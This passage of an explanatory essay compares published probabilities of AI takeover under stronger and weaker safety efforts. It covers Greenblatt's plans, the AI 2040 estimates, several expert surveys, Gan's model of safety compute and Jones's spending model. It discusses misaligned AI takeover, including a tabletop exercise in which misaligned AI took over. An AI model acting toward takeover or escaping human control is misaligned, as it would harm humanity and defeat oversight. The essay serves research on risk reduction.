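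## What probabilities have researchers given for strong and weak efforts?

Invented numbers can illustrate how a team's value depends on the difficulty of alignment, but they aren't evidence of how large the effect is. A few researchers have published estimates of the risk under stronger and weaker efforts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a full set in October 2025.

### Greenblatt's five plans

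Greenblatt sorts possible futures by political will, which is how much governments and companies are prepared to give up to reduce the risk from misalignment. More political will allows more time for safety work. His title names four levels, and he adds a fifth, Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. The likelihoods and risks below are Greenblatt's, taken from a table in a comment by Charbel Raphael, who criticizes the estimates.

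| Plan | Who backs the safety work | Lead time to spend | Likelihood | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Little or none | 15% | 75% |

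In Plan A, the delay allows heavy investment in safety while capabilities increase slowly and under control. In Plan C, the company rushes towards a handoff that may be somewhat makeshift. In Plan D, a small team tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, there is so little to work with that Greenblatt would focus on building political will.

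Multiplying each risk by its likelihood and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38%, more than half of which comes from Plan D. If every Plan D future became a Plan C future, the total would fall by about 11 percentage points (0.45 × 25). Turning every Plan B future into a Plan A future would lower it by only 0.6 points. This fits Greenblatt's conclusion that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

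Charbel Raphael disputes the 13% for Plan B, arguing that the US can't spend one to three years on safety if China is close behind. Greenblatt's brief reply mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then asked Claude to judge the dispute, and Claude estimated about 27%, with a range of 15% to 45%. This estimate is poor evidence, because the prompt asked for a probability "more accurate than 13%", which implied that 13% was wrong. But the objection is reasonable, and accepting it would mean revising the estimates for other plans too. Otherwise Plan B, in which a government has years to spare, would be riskier at 27% than Plan C, in which a company has a few months, at 20%.

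### The step closest to a better team

The step from Plan D to Plan C comes closest to replacing a rushed team with a strong one, because the company starts to back the safety work. Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk falls from 45% under Plan D to 20% under Plan C.

The team accounts for only part of the 25-point difference, because the leaders also change from indifferent to committed and the company has a lead that it is willing to use up. Leaders who already wanted to delay would lower the risk even with a mediocre team.

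The two plans may also occur in different kinds of world. If companies adopt Plan C mainly after their models have misbehaved alarmingly, the 20% describes worlds where alignment is harder than usual, and moving an average Plan D company to Plan C would lower the risk by more than 25 points. If companies adopt Plan C mainly when progress is slow and they feel little pressure, the 20% describes worlds where alignment is easier than usual, and the same move would lower the risk by less than 25 points.

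Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk falls most, by 30 percentage points, between Plan E and Plan D, the first plan with the small team. The odds of takeover (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) fall by a factor of 3.7 from Plan E to Plan D and 3.3 from Plan D to Plan C, but by only 1.7 from Plan C to Plan B and 2.0 from Plan B to Plan A. These figures are consistent with Shlegeris's view, from his ten-person scenario, that the first few concerned people matter most. However, he and Greenblatt worked together at Redwood, so the figures don't independently confirm his view.

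In an online debate, one researcher made a more direct guess that takeover risk might fall from 50% to 5% if people did huge amounts of fairly ordinary machine-learning research very well and at the right time. That is nearly twice the reduction between Plan D and Plan C, but it assumes far more work than a small team could do. A critic in the debate agreed that the size of the reduction was unclear. The critic was baffled that most of the field had given up on understanding how to build a limited AI system properly, apparently in the hope that AI would do the alignment work.

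### What the authors of AI 2040 expect

In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors published Plan A, a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group also describes Plans B, C and D, defined slightly differently from Greenblatt's originals. For a supplement comparing the plans, co-author Eli Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding takeover. Hamamoto (2026) reports these estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*, and the table converts them into risks of takeover. "Takeoff" here is the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over.

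| Plan | Greenblatt's risk, 2025 | Lifland's risk, 2026 | Lifland's length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 28% | About 6 years |
| B | 13% | 50% | About 2–3 years |
| C | 20% | 60% | About 1.1 years |
| D | 45% | 75% | About 1 year |

Lifland assumes that someone attempts each plan from early 2029 and says he is "very much not confident" in the precise values. His Plan D requires a company to spend at least 1% of its resources on safety, and anything less counts as Plan E. Anthropic's 6% of research compute would probably meet that threshold.

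Moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers Lifland's estimate of the risk by 15 percentage points but lengthens the takeoff by only about five weeks. Five extra weeks could hardly lower the risk that much on their own, even if the company paused when its AI systems were most useful for research. Lifland presumably also expects a company willing to pause to make better use of its people and compute, which is closer than extra time to what a strong team means.

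His comparison also includes the amount of safety work. Plan D gets about 200 researcher-years and as much computing as 500,000 H100s, a common AI chip, could do in a year. Plan A gets a million researcher-years and 100 billion chip-years. With 5,000 times the labour and 200,000 times the compute, the risk falls by 47 percentage points. Spread evenly over the 12 or so doublings of labour, that is less than 4 points per doubling, including the effects of more compute, more time and an international agreement. If the first few people matter most, the early doublings would reduce the risk by more than that and the later ones by less.

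Estimates of the takeover risk under Plan C differ sharply. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. (Lifland's supplement gives a somewhat higher figure because it treats companies that slow down under domestic regulation as a separate case.) For Plan D, the estimates range from 45% for Greenblatt to 90% for Kokotajlo.

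Kokotajlo's probability of takeover therefore falls from 90% to 70%, and Greenblatt's from 45% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks takeover is much more likely than Greenblatt does, but they give similar estimates of how much the step reduces the risk, 20 and 25 percentage points. The odds of takeover also fall by similar factors, 3.9 for Kokotajlo and 3.3 for Greenblatt. Kokotajlo's 20 points are only approximate because his two figures come from different parts of the AI 2040 material, with somewhat different assumptions.

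The authors have a low opinion of Plan C because they expect the company's safety staff to be few and hurried, and to overrate their own results. They think a few months of slowdown would therefore not be enough. If they are right, even Plan C has something like a rushed team. A company in that position with a very strong team might do better than their figures suggest.

### Do their later statements fit?

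The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, which contains Greenblatt's and Larsen's ideas, calls takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimate of 20%, but Larsen's is about 70% and the two average 45%, so the wording looks like a compromise between their views.

The roadmap quite generously assumes that the company has a lead and that its leaders will make great sacrifices to reduce the risk. But it also assumes they are inclined to keep going, and will accept a large chance of takeover if that improves their chances of winning. The plan sometimes has the company proceed despite substantial risk, because waiting would bring dangers from outside the company.

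Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, a very large effort, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview. That is about twice Greenblatt's original 7%, but their estimates differ by many more percentage points on Plans C and D, which involve smaller efforts.

But 15% is also lower than the 19% to 30% takeover risk that AI 2040 gives for Plan A. Kokotajlo may think that some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe, or he may have been speaking loosely. Greenblatt's position is harder to explain. If his estimate for Plan A is in that range, it has more than doubled since 2025, while his figures for Plans C and D have not changed. His earlier figure may have left out badly run attempts and agreements that collapse, which AI 2040 probably includes in Plan A. That explanation is more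 likely than that he now thinks a decade of international cooperation is hardly safer than a few months at one company.

Kokotajlo's 15% also depends on more than time. He told 80,000 Hours that alignment will probably take more than a year, and that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each as good as a person and thinking a hundred times as fast, could finish in a few years. Overall, he thinks people will not solve the problem in time.

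Larsen has said that what matters most is how the chance of solving alignment rises with the years of lead time spent on it. He said his group was trying to survey the thinkers it most respects about this, but it does not appear to have published any results. Lifland's table is the nearest substitute, but political conditions in it vary along with time. A good version of the survey would ask each person for two estimates for the same number of years, one assuming a strong team and the other a rushed one.

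### The 2021 survey on too little safety research

Rob Bensinger of MIRI came closer to asking about the effect itself in a survey of people working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He first asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity does too little technical AI safety research. He then asked the same question about a loss of value caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

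A note made the first question unusually precise by having respondents compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers working for 200 years before anyone built AGI. The answer is the chance that this effort would turn a bad outcome into a good one. If extra research never makes matters worse, that chance equals the risk with humanity's actual effort minus the risk with the huge effort.

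The median answer to the first question was 20% and the mean about 30%. For the second, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. So respondents tended to think that enough research would prevent much of the loss from misaligned AI, but by no means all of it.

Two million researcher-years is twice the size of Lifland's Plan A and far beyond any company's team. The 20% is therefore better read as the median respondent's rough ceiling on what better technical work could achieve. A future that is "drastically less" valuable than it could have been also need not involve extinction or loss of control, and one respondent wasn't sure whether to count a future that was great but could have been far better.

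Respondents often commented on how much authority the researchers would have. One, who gave 15% and 30%, imagined the ten thousand researchers handing a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might not follow it. This respondent would have been much more optimistic if the researchers built the system themselves. Another, who gave 20% and 90%, thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. A third pointed out that a civilisation willing to pause for such a project would already have removed most of the risk. The same difficulty arises in separating a team's effect from that of the leaders who support it.

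Only 44 of about 117 people replied, and their answers varied widely by employer. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a companion post, gives the breakdown for the first question. People who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 70%, while those who named another employer gave a mean of about 19% and a median of 10%. Only 5 of the 27 people who named an employer were from MIRI, but including them raised the mean from about 19% to 28%.

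People in this small field were also poor at guessing one another's views. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question, but only 58% did. A reader guessed too low, predicting means of 40% for MIRI and 7% for everyone else.

Some respondents may also have adjusted their answers to look reasonable. A commenter on Bensinger's survey results remembered taking a similar survey in 2020 and feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. The commenter gave the honest figure anyway, but others might not have.

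### Why overall risk does not reveal the team's effect

More recent surveys mostly ask for a single probability of disaster. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Globaia's *How It Could Go* reports the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers and a 2022 forecasting tournament.

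| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | An extremely bad outcome from AI, with no date | 10% (median) |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% (median) |

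The safety leaders' mean was 34.1%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their estimates did not all cover the same outcomes. One said that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another did not count a future in which humanity deliberately hands over to a successor species that shares many of its values.

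Estimates can differ greatly just because they define catastrophe differently. Greenblatt has guessed that extinction is about 25% likely if AI takes over. He puts the overall risk of takeover at 38%, which implies roughly a 10% chance of extinction. The 10% figure sounds much less alarming, although it describes the same beliefs.

Selection also affects these estimates. People who attend a summit on existential risk have usually already decided that the risk is high. The AI Impacts survey covers a much broader group, and its median doubled from 5% in 2023. Most of its questions are shown to only some respondents, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that these people are chosen at random, so the smaller groups are representative of everyone who replied. Random selection can't correct for researchers who don't reply. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, but worried researchers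 were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be about 18%.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure the effect of alignment teams. Someone who says 25% might think that the risk is 10% with a strong team and 40% with a rushed one, a difference of 30 percentage points, and that the two are equally likely. Someone else might say 25% because they think the risk is the same with either team.

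A low estimate can be just as ambiguous, because an optimist may think alignment is easy or may be relying on companies to hire excellent teams. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is unusual in having specified which he means. In January 2026, according to Transformer, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Future alignment research could therefore lower his estimate by at most eight percentage points. By his own account, he would have put that maximum several times higher a month earlier.

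The summit survey asked which fields should get significantly more resources. Only 15% of respondents put technical AI safety research among their top three, which ranked it tenth of 14 options. Respondents were judging where extra money and people would help most, and companies already pay for a lot of technical work, so the low ranking doesn't show that they thought the research ineffective. The broad view in memos written for the summit was that talent limits the field more than funding does. If so, a rushed team would struggle to become a strong one even with a large budget.

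### Can anyone score these forecasts?

Greenblatt has a very good forecasting record. He came second of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI forecasting, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project graded its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. These results are a reason to take the group seriously about how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust its takeover probabilities, because predictions about an AI takeover have not yet been tested.

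The estimates are also hard to test because events will follow only one course. Greenblatt gives Plan C an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, and Kokotajlo gives it 30%. If a company carries out Plan C and no takeover follows, that would favour Greenblatt's estimate by less than three to one, which is useful evidence but not decisive. If a takeover does follow, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. The estimated difference between Plan C and Plan D could never be tested directly, because nobody would see what the same company would have done under the other plan.

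Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with a tentative agreement on something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, so the exercises can't show how likely a given effort is to succeed. They tell us more about how people might waste the time they gain. In one exercise, an international agreement restricted compute so tightly that few people could work with the AI systems. Alignment had barely improved when a new government ended the restrictions several years later, and misaligned AI then took over.

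Agreement among the experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them know one another and share assumptions. Greenblatt helped write AI 2040, which uses the framework from his original plans. Shlegeris puts the probability of takeover within ten years at about 35%, close to the 38% implied by his colleague's figures. Some of the summit's attendees read memos about the main risks before answering, and one critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of the thinking on the subject. If 59 people have learned from the same few writers, their average may be little more informative than those writers' own estimates.

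The people a researcher talks to can also affect how alarming a risk estimate seems. The speaker in a 2023 talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, later admitted having lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover was. It had seemed low because the speaker used to give a much higher figure and spent a lot of time arguing with people who still did. Conversations with Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who leads METR, changed the speaker's mind.

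Researchers could test expert judgement more easily by asking for predictions about smaller questions. For instance, forecasters could predict how much more often well-staffed groups would find the planted fault in a series of auditing games than hurried groups would. Someone who consistently predicted this gap accurately would have shown some understanding of what extra staff and time can do, though their forecasts about catastrophe would still be guesses.

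## How can a team's effect on risk be calculated?

Expert forecasts usually describe whole scenarios, in which the team, its leaders and the time available all change together. A formal model can change one of these and hold the others fixed. The fullest example is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), by the economist Gan, in which a company moves computing power from its customers to safety research without changing how fast capability advances. The result depends heavily on how much protection Gan assumes a month of safety research provides.

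### From monthly hazard to the chance of catastrophe

Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. As in Gan's race model, monthly hazards add up to the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. The probability is slightly lower than H because each later month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. This gap widens as H grows, so doubling H from 1.386 to 2.772 raises the probability only from 75% to 94%.

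Hazards from several companies also add up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives an example in which three leading companies each run a risk of about 1% a month. Over 18 months, their combined hazard is H = 0.54, which means a 42% chance of catastrophe. The group admits that this is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, US aviation rules permit at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

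### Capability, knowledge and danger

The model covers the same 18-month takeoff period as Gan's race model, with capability, F, rising from 0 to 1. The company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety research therefore gets about 9% of the company's research compute, somewhat more than the 6% Anthropic measured.

Three equations describe what happens:

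Monthly gain in capability = φ(F) × √(xK)

Monthly gain in safety knowledge = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s / 5%)]

Hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × monthly gain in capability] × e^(−S)

In the first equation, x is the share of compute used for capability research and K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better AI models do research faster. Progress therefore accelerates, with the company taking 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second.

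In the second equation, s is the share of compute used for safety research. At the usual 5%, the company gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month. Half of this needs no dedicated compute, since staff can learn from models already in use. The other half depends on safety compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If the company put all its compute into safety, it would learn 2.7 times as fast as it does at 5%.

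The third equation combines two kinds of hazard. State hazard, h(F), builds up each month that a company runs a model of a given capability, because the model has more chances to do harm. Step hazard, k(F), comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Accumulated safety knowledge, S, reduces both. One month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and eight months halve it.

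A slowdown affects the two kinds of hazard differently. At full speed, H is 1.386, with half from each kind. If the company took twice as long to make each gain in capability but learned nothing in the extra time, the state hazard would double and the step hazard would stay the same. H would rise to 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same scenario, calculates that the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A constant hazard of 1.2 a month would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within one month. Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

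### What more safety compute achieves

Gan then lets the company take compute from its customers, as long as the customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. The three policies below that raise the safety share all reach this limit.

| Share of compute for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
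| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by month 15 | 51% |

The third policy shows how the calculation works. With 25.8% of compute, the company learns 1.64 times as fast as usual. By month 12 it has about 0.66 more units of knowledge than it otherwise would, which cuts all later hazard by 48%. Since 88% of the hazard comes after month 12, total hazard falls by nearly half.

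Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25%, which the last policy lowers to 14%. The policy cuts the hazard by about half in both cases, although the fall from 75% to 51% looks much larger. H falls from 1.386 to 0.713 when the starting risk is 75%, and from 0.288 to 0.151 when it is 25%. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because Gan creates the 25% case by dividing all the hazards by the same number, so the proportional cut has to be the same.

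| Starting risk | Risk after the best early spending | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| 75% | 51% | 24 points |
| 25% | 14% | 11 points |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points |

A policy that exactly halved the hazard would reduce risk the most, by 25 percentage points, when the starting risk was 75%. Gan's main case is close to this, so it makes the policy look almost as good as it can. The same arithmetic helps explain why a strong team made the most difference at the middle level in the example with three levels of difficulty.

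As customers sacrifice more, each further sacrifice reduces the risk by less. If they give up 34.5% of the value of their services instead of 11.5%, the risk falls to 36%. Doubling that 34.5% lowers the risk only to 30%.

The company could also take compute from capability research. With Gan's main numbers, this would lower the 51% by less than one further point. But in Gan's model, slowing capability research to free compute for safety becomes worthwhile if capability research uses more than 64% of compute. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Its stock-market filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than paying customers, though this includes free users and some safety work, so it is only a rough guide to the share used for capability research.

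### Is it better to spend early?

Safety research works better early in this model, partly because knowledge gained in the first month lowers the risk in every later month, and most of the danger has passed by the last month. Customers also lose less when safety research takes a quarter of the compute at the start, because the company then has an eighth of the compute it will have at the end and its models are less useful.

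The third reason is more questionable. Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, not the amount, so the company learns as much from a quarter of its chips in month 1 as from a quarter in month 18, when it has eight times as many. If learning also grew with the square root of total compute, the growth in compute would no longer favour early spending, though the other two reasons would remain.

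Gan also assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of the period but doesn't speed up safety research. The second assumption is hard to defend, given how well AI agents have already done on some alignment problems. Gan's proof that safety should come early holds unless safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive by the end of the period. A tenfold rise, matching the one for capability research, would exceed that, and later spending might then be better.

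The AI 2040 alignment roadmap advises a company to save most of its lead for a pause shortly before handoff. Gan's companion paper gives some idea of when that would be right. It considers a 12-month pause in which all the compute for capability research goes to safety. Under the main assumptions, pausing at once is best and lowers the risk to 15%. Pausing at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. If, in addition, half of what the company learned on its first models is useless on its last ones, the best time to begin is month 9, but the risk is then only slightly lower, at 27% compared with 30% for pausing at once.

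### When safety work also advances capability

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. To account for this, Gan counts each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability research. If the company devotes 14.5% of its compute to safety throughout, this adjustment raises the calculated risk from 58.1% to 58.7%. The increase is tiny because the extra capability research speeds up progress by only about 2%.

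The spillover matters more for deciding how to divide the compute. Customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose, so the company could do more safety research within the same budget. A regulator who knew this in advance could lower the risk to about 53%. Without a spillover, a regulator could choose constant shares before knowing how productive safety research was and still come within 0.15 points of the best choice.

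The "fifth of a unit" is an assumption. It leaves out the most worrying kind of spillover, which is a new method, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose effect on capability depends little on the compute spent inventing it. Even if Gan counted safety compute as equal to capability research, raising the safety share to 14.5% would speed up progress by only about 8%.

### How the power of safety research gets into the model

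Most of the results depend on the figure of 0.086 units of knowledge a month, which nobody has measured. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which also supplied the 75% risk and the 18 months. In the example, outside assessors think the risk could fall to about 40% under a "safety-case regime", in which they estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The US would have time for this because China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

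Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with 5% of compute in safety research, and calculates how productive the research must be to lower the risk to 40%. A 40% risk means a total hazard (H) of 0.511. The pause adds 0.018, since even the first model is slightly dangerous, so the later hazard must fall from 1.386 to 0.493. A year of research must therefore remove 64% of the later hazard, which works out to 0.086 units a month.

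Gan starts from a judgement that a particular regime would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, attributes the improvement to a year of research, and then calculates what more research would do. Because the calculation assumes that research lowers the risk, its result cannot be evidence that safety research works.

The calculation also credits research with too much of the fall in hazard, because the AI Futures Project expects the regime to do much more than give researchers time. It would also give companies reason to withdraw a misaligned model, use safer designs and pay for expensive monitoring. If only half of the fall in hazard came from what researchers learned during the year, the monthly gain would be about 0.034, and spending 25.8% on safety for a year would cut later hazard by about 23% instead of 48%.

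### Which assumptions matter most?

Gan tries other values for the effect of the pause. If the pause would lower the risk to 30% instead of 40%, the best early spending lowers it to 43%. If the pause would lower the risk only to 50%, the best early spending lowers it to 58%. The length of the takeoff matters even more. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, with the same starting risk of 75%, the policy lowers the risk to 25% because the company has twice as long to learn. Changing the balance between state and step hazard, or how late the danger comes, moves the 51% figure by less than half a percentage point.

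The next table gives results for different kinds of safety research. Here Gan keeps each model's underlying danger the same, so the risk changes even for a company that spends only the usual 5%. The last column converts Gan's probabilities into hazard.

| Assumption | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% | Cut in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
| Research 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |
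| Research half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| Research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Half of early knowledge fails on the last models | 87.4% | 77.1% | 29% |
| Danger continues after the takeoff period | 99.98% | 99.25% | About 43% |

Gan normally assumes that the danger ends after 18 months because very capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. The last row shows the results if the danger continues instead. Extra safety compute still removes about two-fifths of the hazard, but so much remains that catastrophe is almost certain anyway.

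Gan directly models only a team's compute, so companies with brilliant and mediocre researchers get the same result if their teams use the same share of compute. One could represent better staff as more productive research. According to the table, a team that learned 1.5 times as fast on the usual 5% of compute would lower the risk from 75% to 51%, as much as the best policy for spending extra compute. But nobody knows whether a strong team learns hardly any faster than a rushed one, 1.5 times as fast, or five times as fast.

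The model also leaves out the team's authority. Gan assumes that the company follows the plan and that everything its researchers learn makes its models safer immediately. If leaders acted on only half of what the team learned, the effect would be the same as halving research productivity. With 5% of compute used for safety, the risk would then be 93.5% instead of 75%. Gan's race model uses the same figure for a year of safety research, so its results depend on the same guess.

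### How much is the reduction worth?

Gan chooses the size of the customers' sacrifice without asking what a lower risk is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much it would make sense to spend on reducing the risk from AI. The US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

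The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies this formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk that remains. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of average consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption. If η is only 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP would be worthwhile.

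Jones's fuller calculation includes an assumption about how spending affects the risk. The baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones gives no weight to future generations and finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is a huge sum for a reduction of a third of a percentage point, and it follows from the high value that governments already place on a life.

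The best budget depends on how well the spending works, but more effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend, by Jones's calculation, falls from 15.8% to 7.2%. If it would remove 80%, the best share is 12.5%, because a smaller budget already removes most of the removable risk. An excellent alignment team might likewise need less money than a fairly good one.

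If the spending is ineffective enough, the best amount is zero. Jones finds that spending is worthwhile only if this product is greater than 1:

fraction removed by one year's GDP × years available × value of the removable risk

In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, where 0.6 means that people would give up 60% of a year's GDP to remove the half of the risk that spending can affect. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and spending nothing would be better.

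Jones also ran the calculation 10 million times with random values for the main inputs. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The results show how widely the answer can vary, but the inputs aren't based on measurements of what safety spending achieves.

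These sums are also far more than alignment teams could use. At Jones's figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, 1% of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and the field is already short of talented people. Jones's budget would have to cover every way of reducing the risk, including better defences for society. Jones makes a strong case that reducing a 1% risk is worth a lot of money, but the paper doesn't show how much of that money an alignment team could use effectively to reduce the risk.

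### What data could replace the guesses?

Some of Gan's inputs would be fairly easy to measure. The audited disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would show how a company divides its compute. They would also list idle chips, such as spares and new racks not yet running. Gan's model needs this information because idle compute does nothing for customers. The spillover would be harder to measure, because Dean and Larsen class all work with any capability benefit, however small, as capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain by using the capability insights from its safety research. Such estimates could replace Gan's assumption that safety compute counts for a fifth as much as capability research.

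To measure the power of safety research, independent assessors with access to a company could rate the risk from the same model before and after its alignment team applied a new method, without being told which version was which. Suppose they put the hazard at 2% a month before and 1.5% after. The gain in knowledge would be the natural logarithm of 2 / 1.5, or 0.29 units, which takes more than three months at Gan's rate. The ratings would still be opinions, and a method that worked on one model might fail on the next, so the assessors would have to repeat the ratings with later models.

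If the assessors did this at several companies with similar amounts of safety compute, they could compare how fast each alignment team learned. Part of any difference would be due to company leaders, since some would let their team use more of what it found. The assessors could reduce this problem by also rating versions of the models that include every fix the team recommended, even those the leaders refused.
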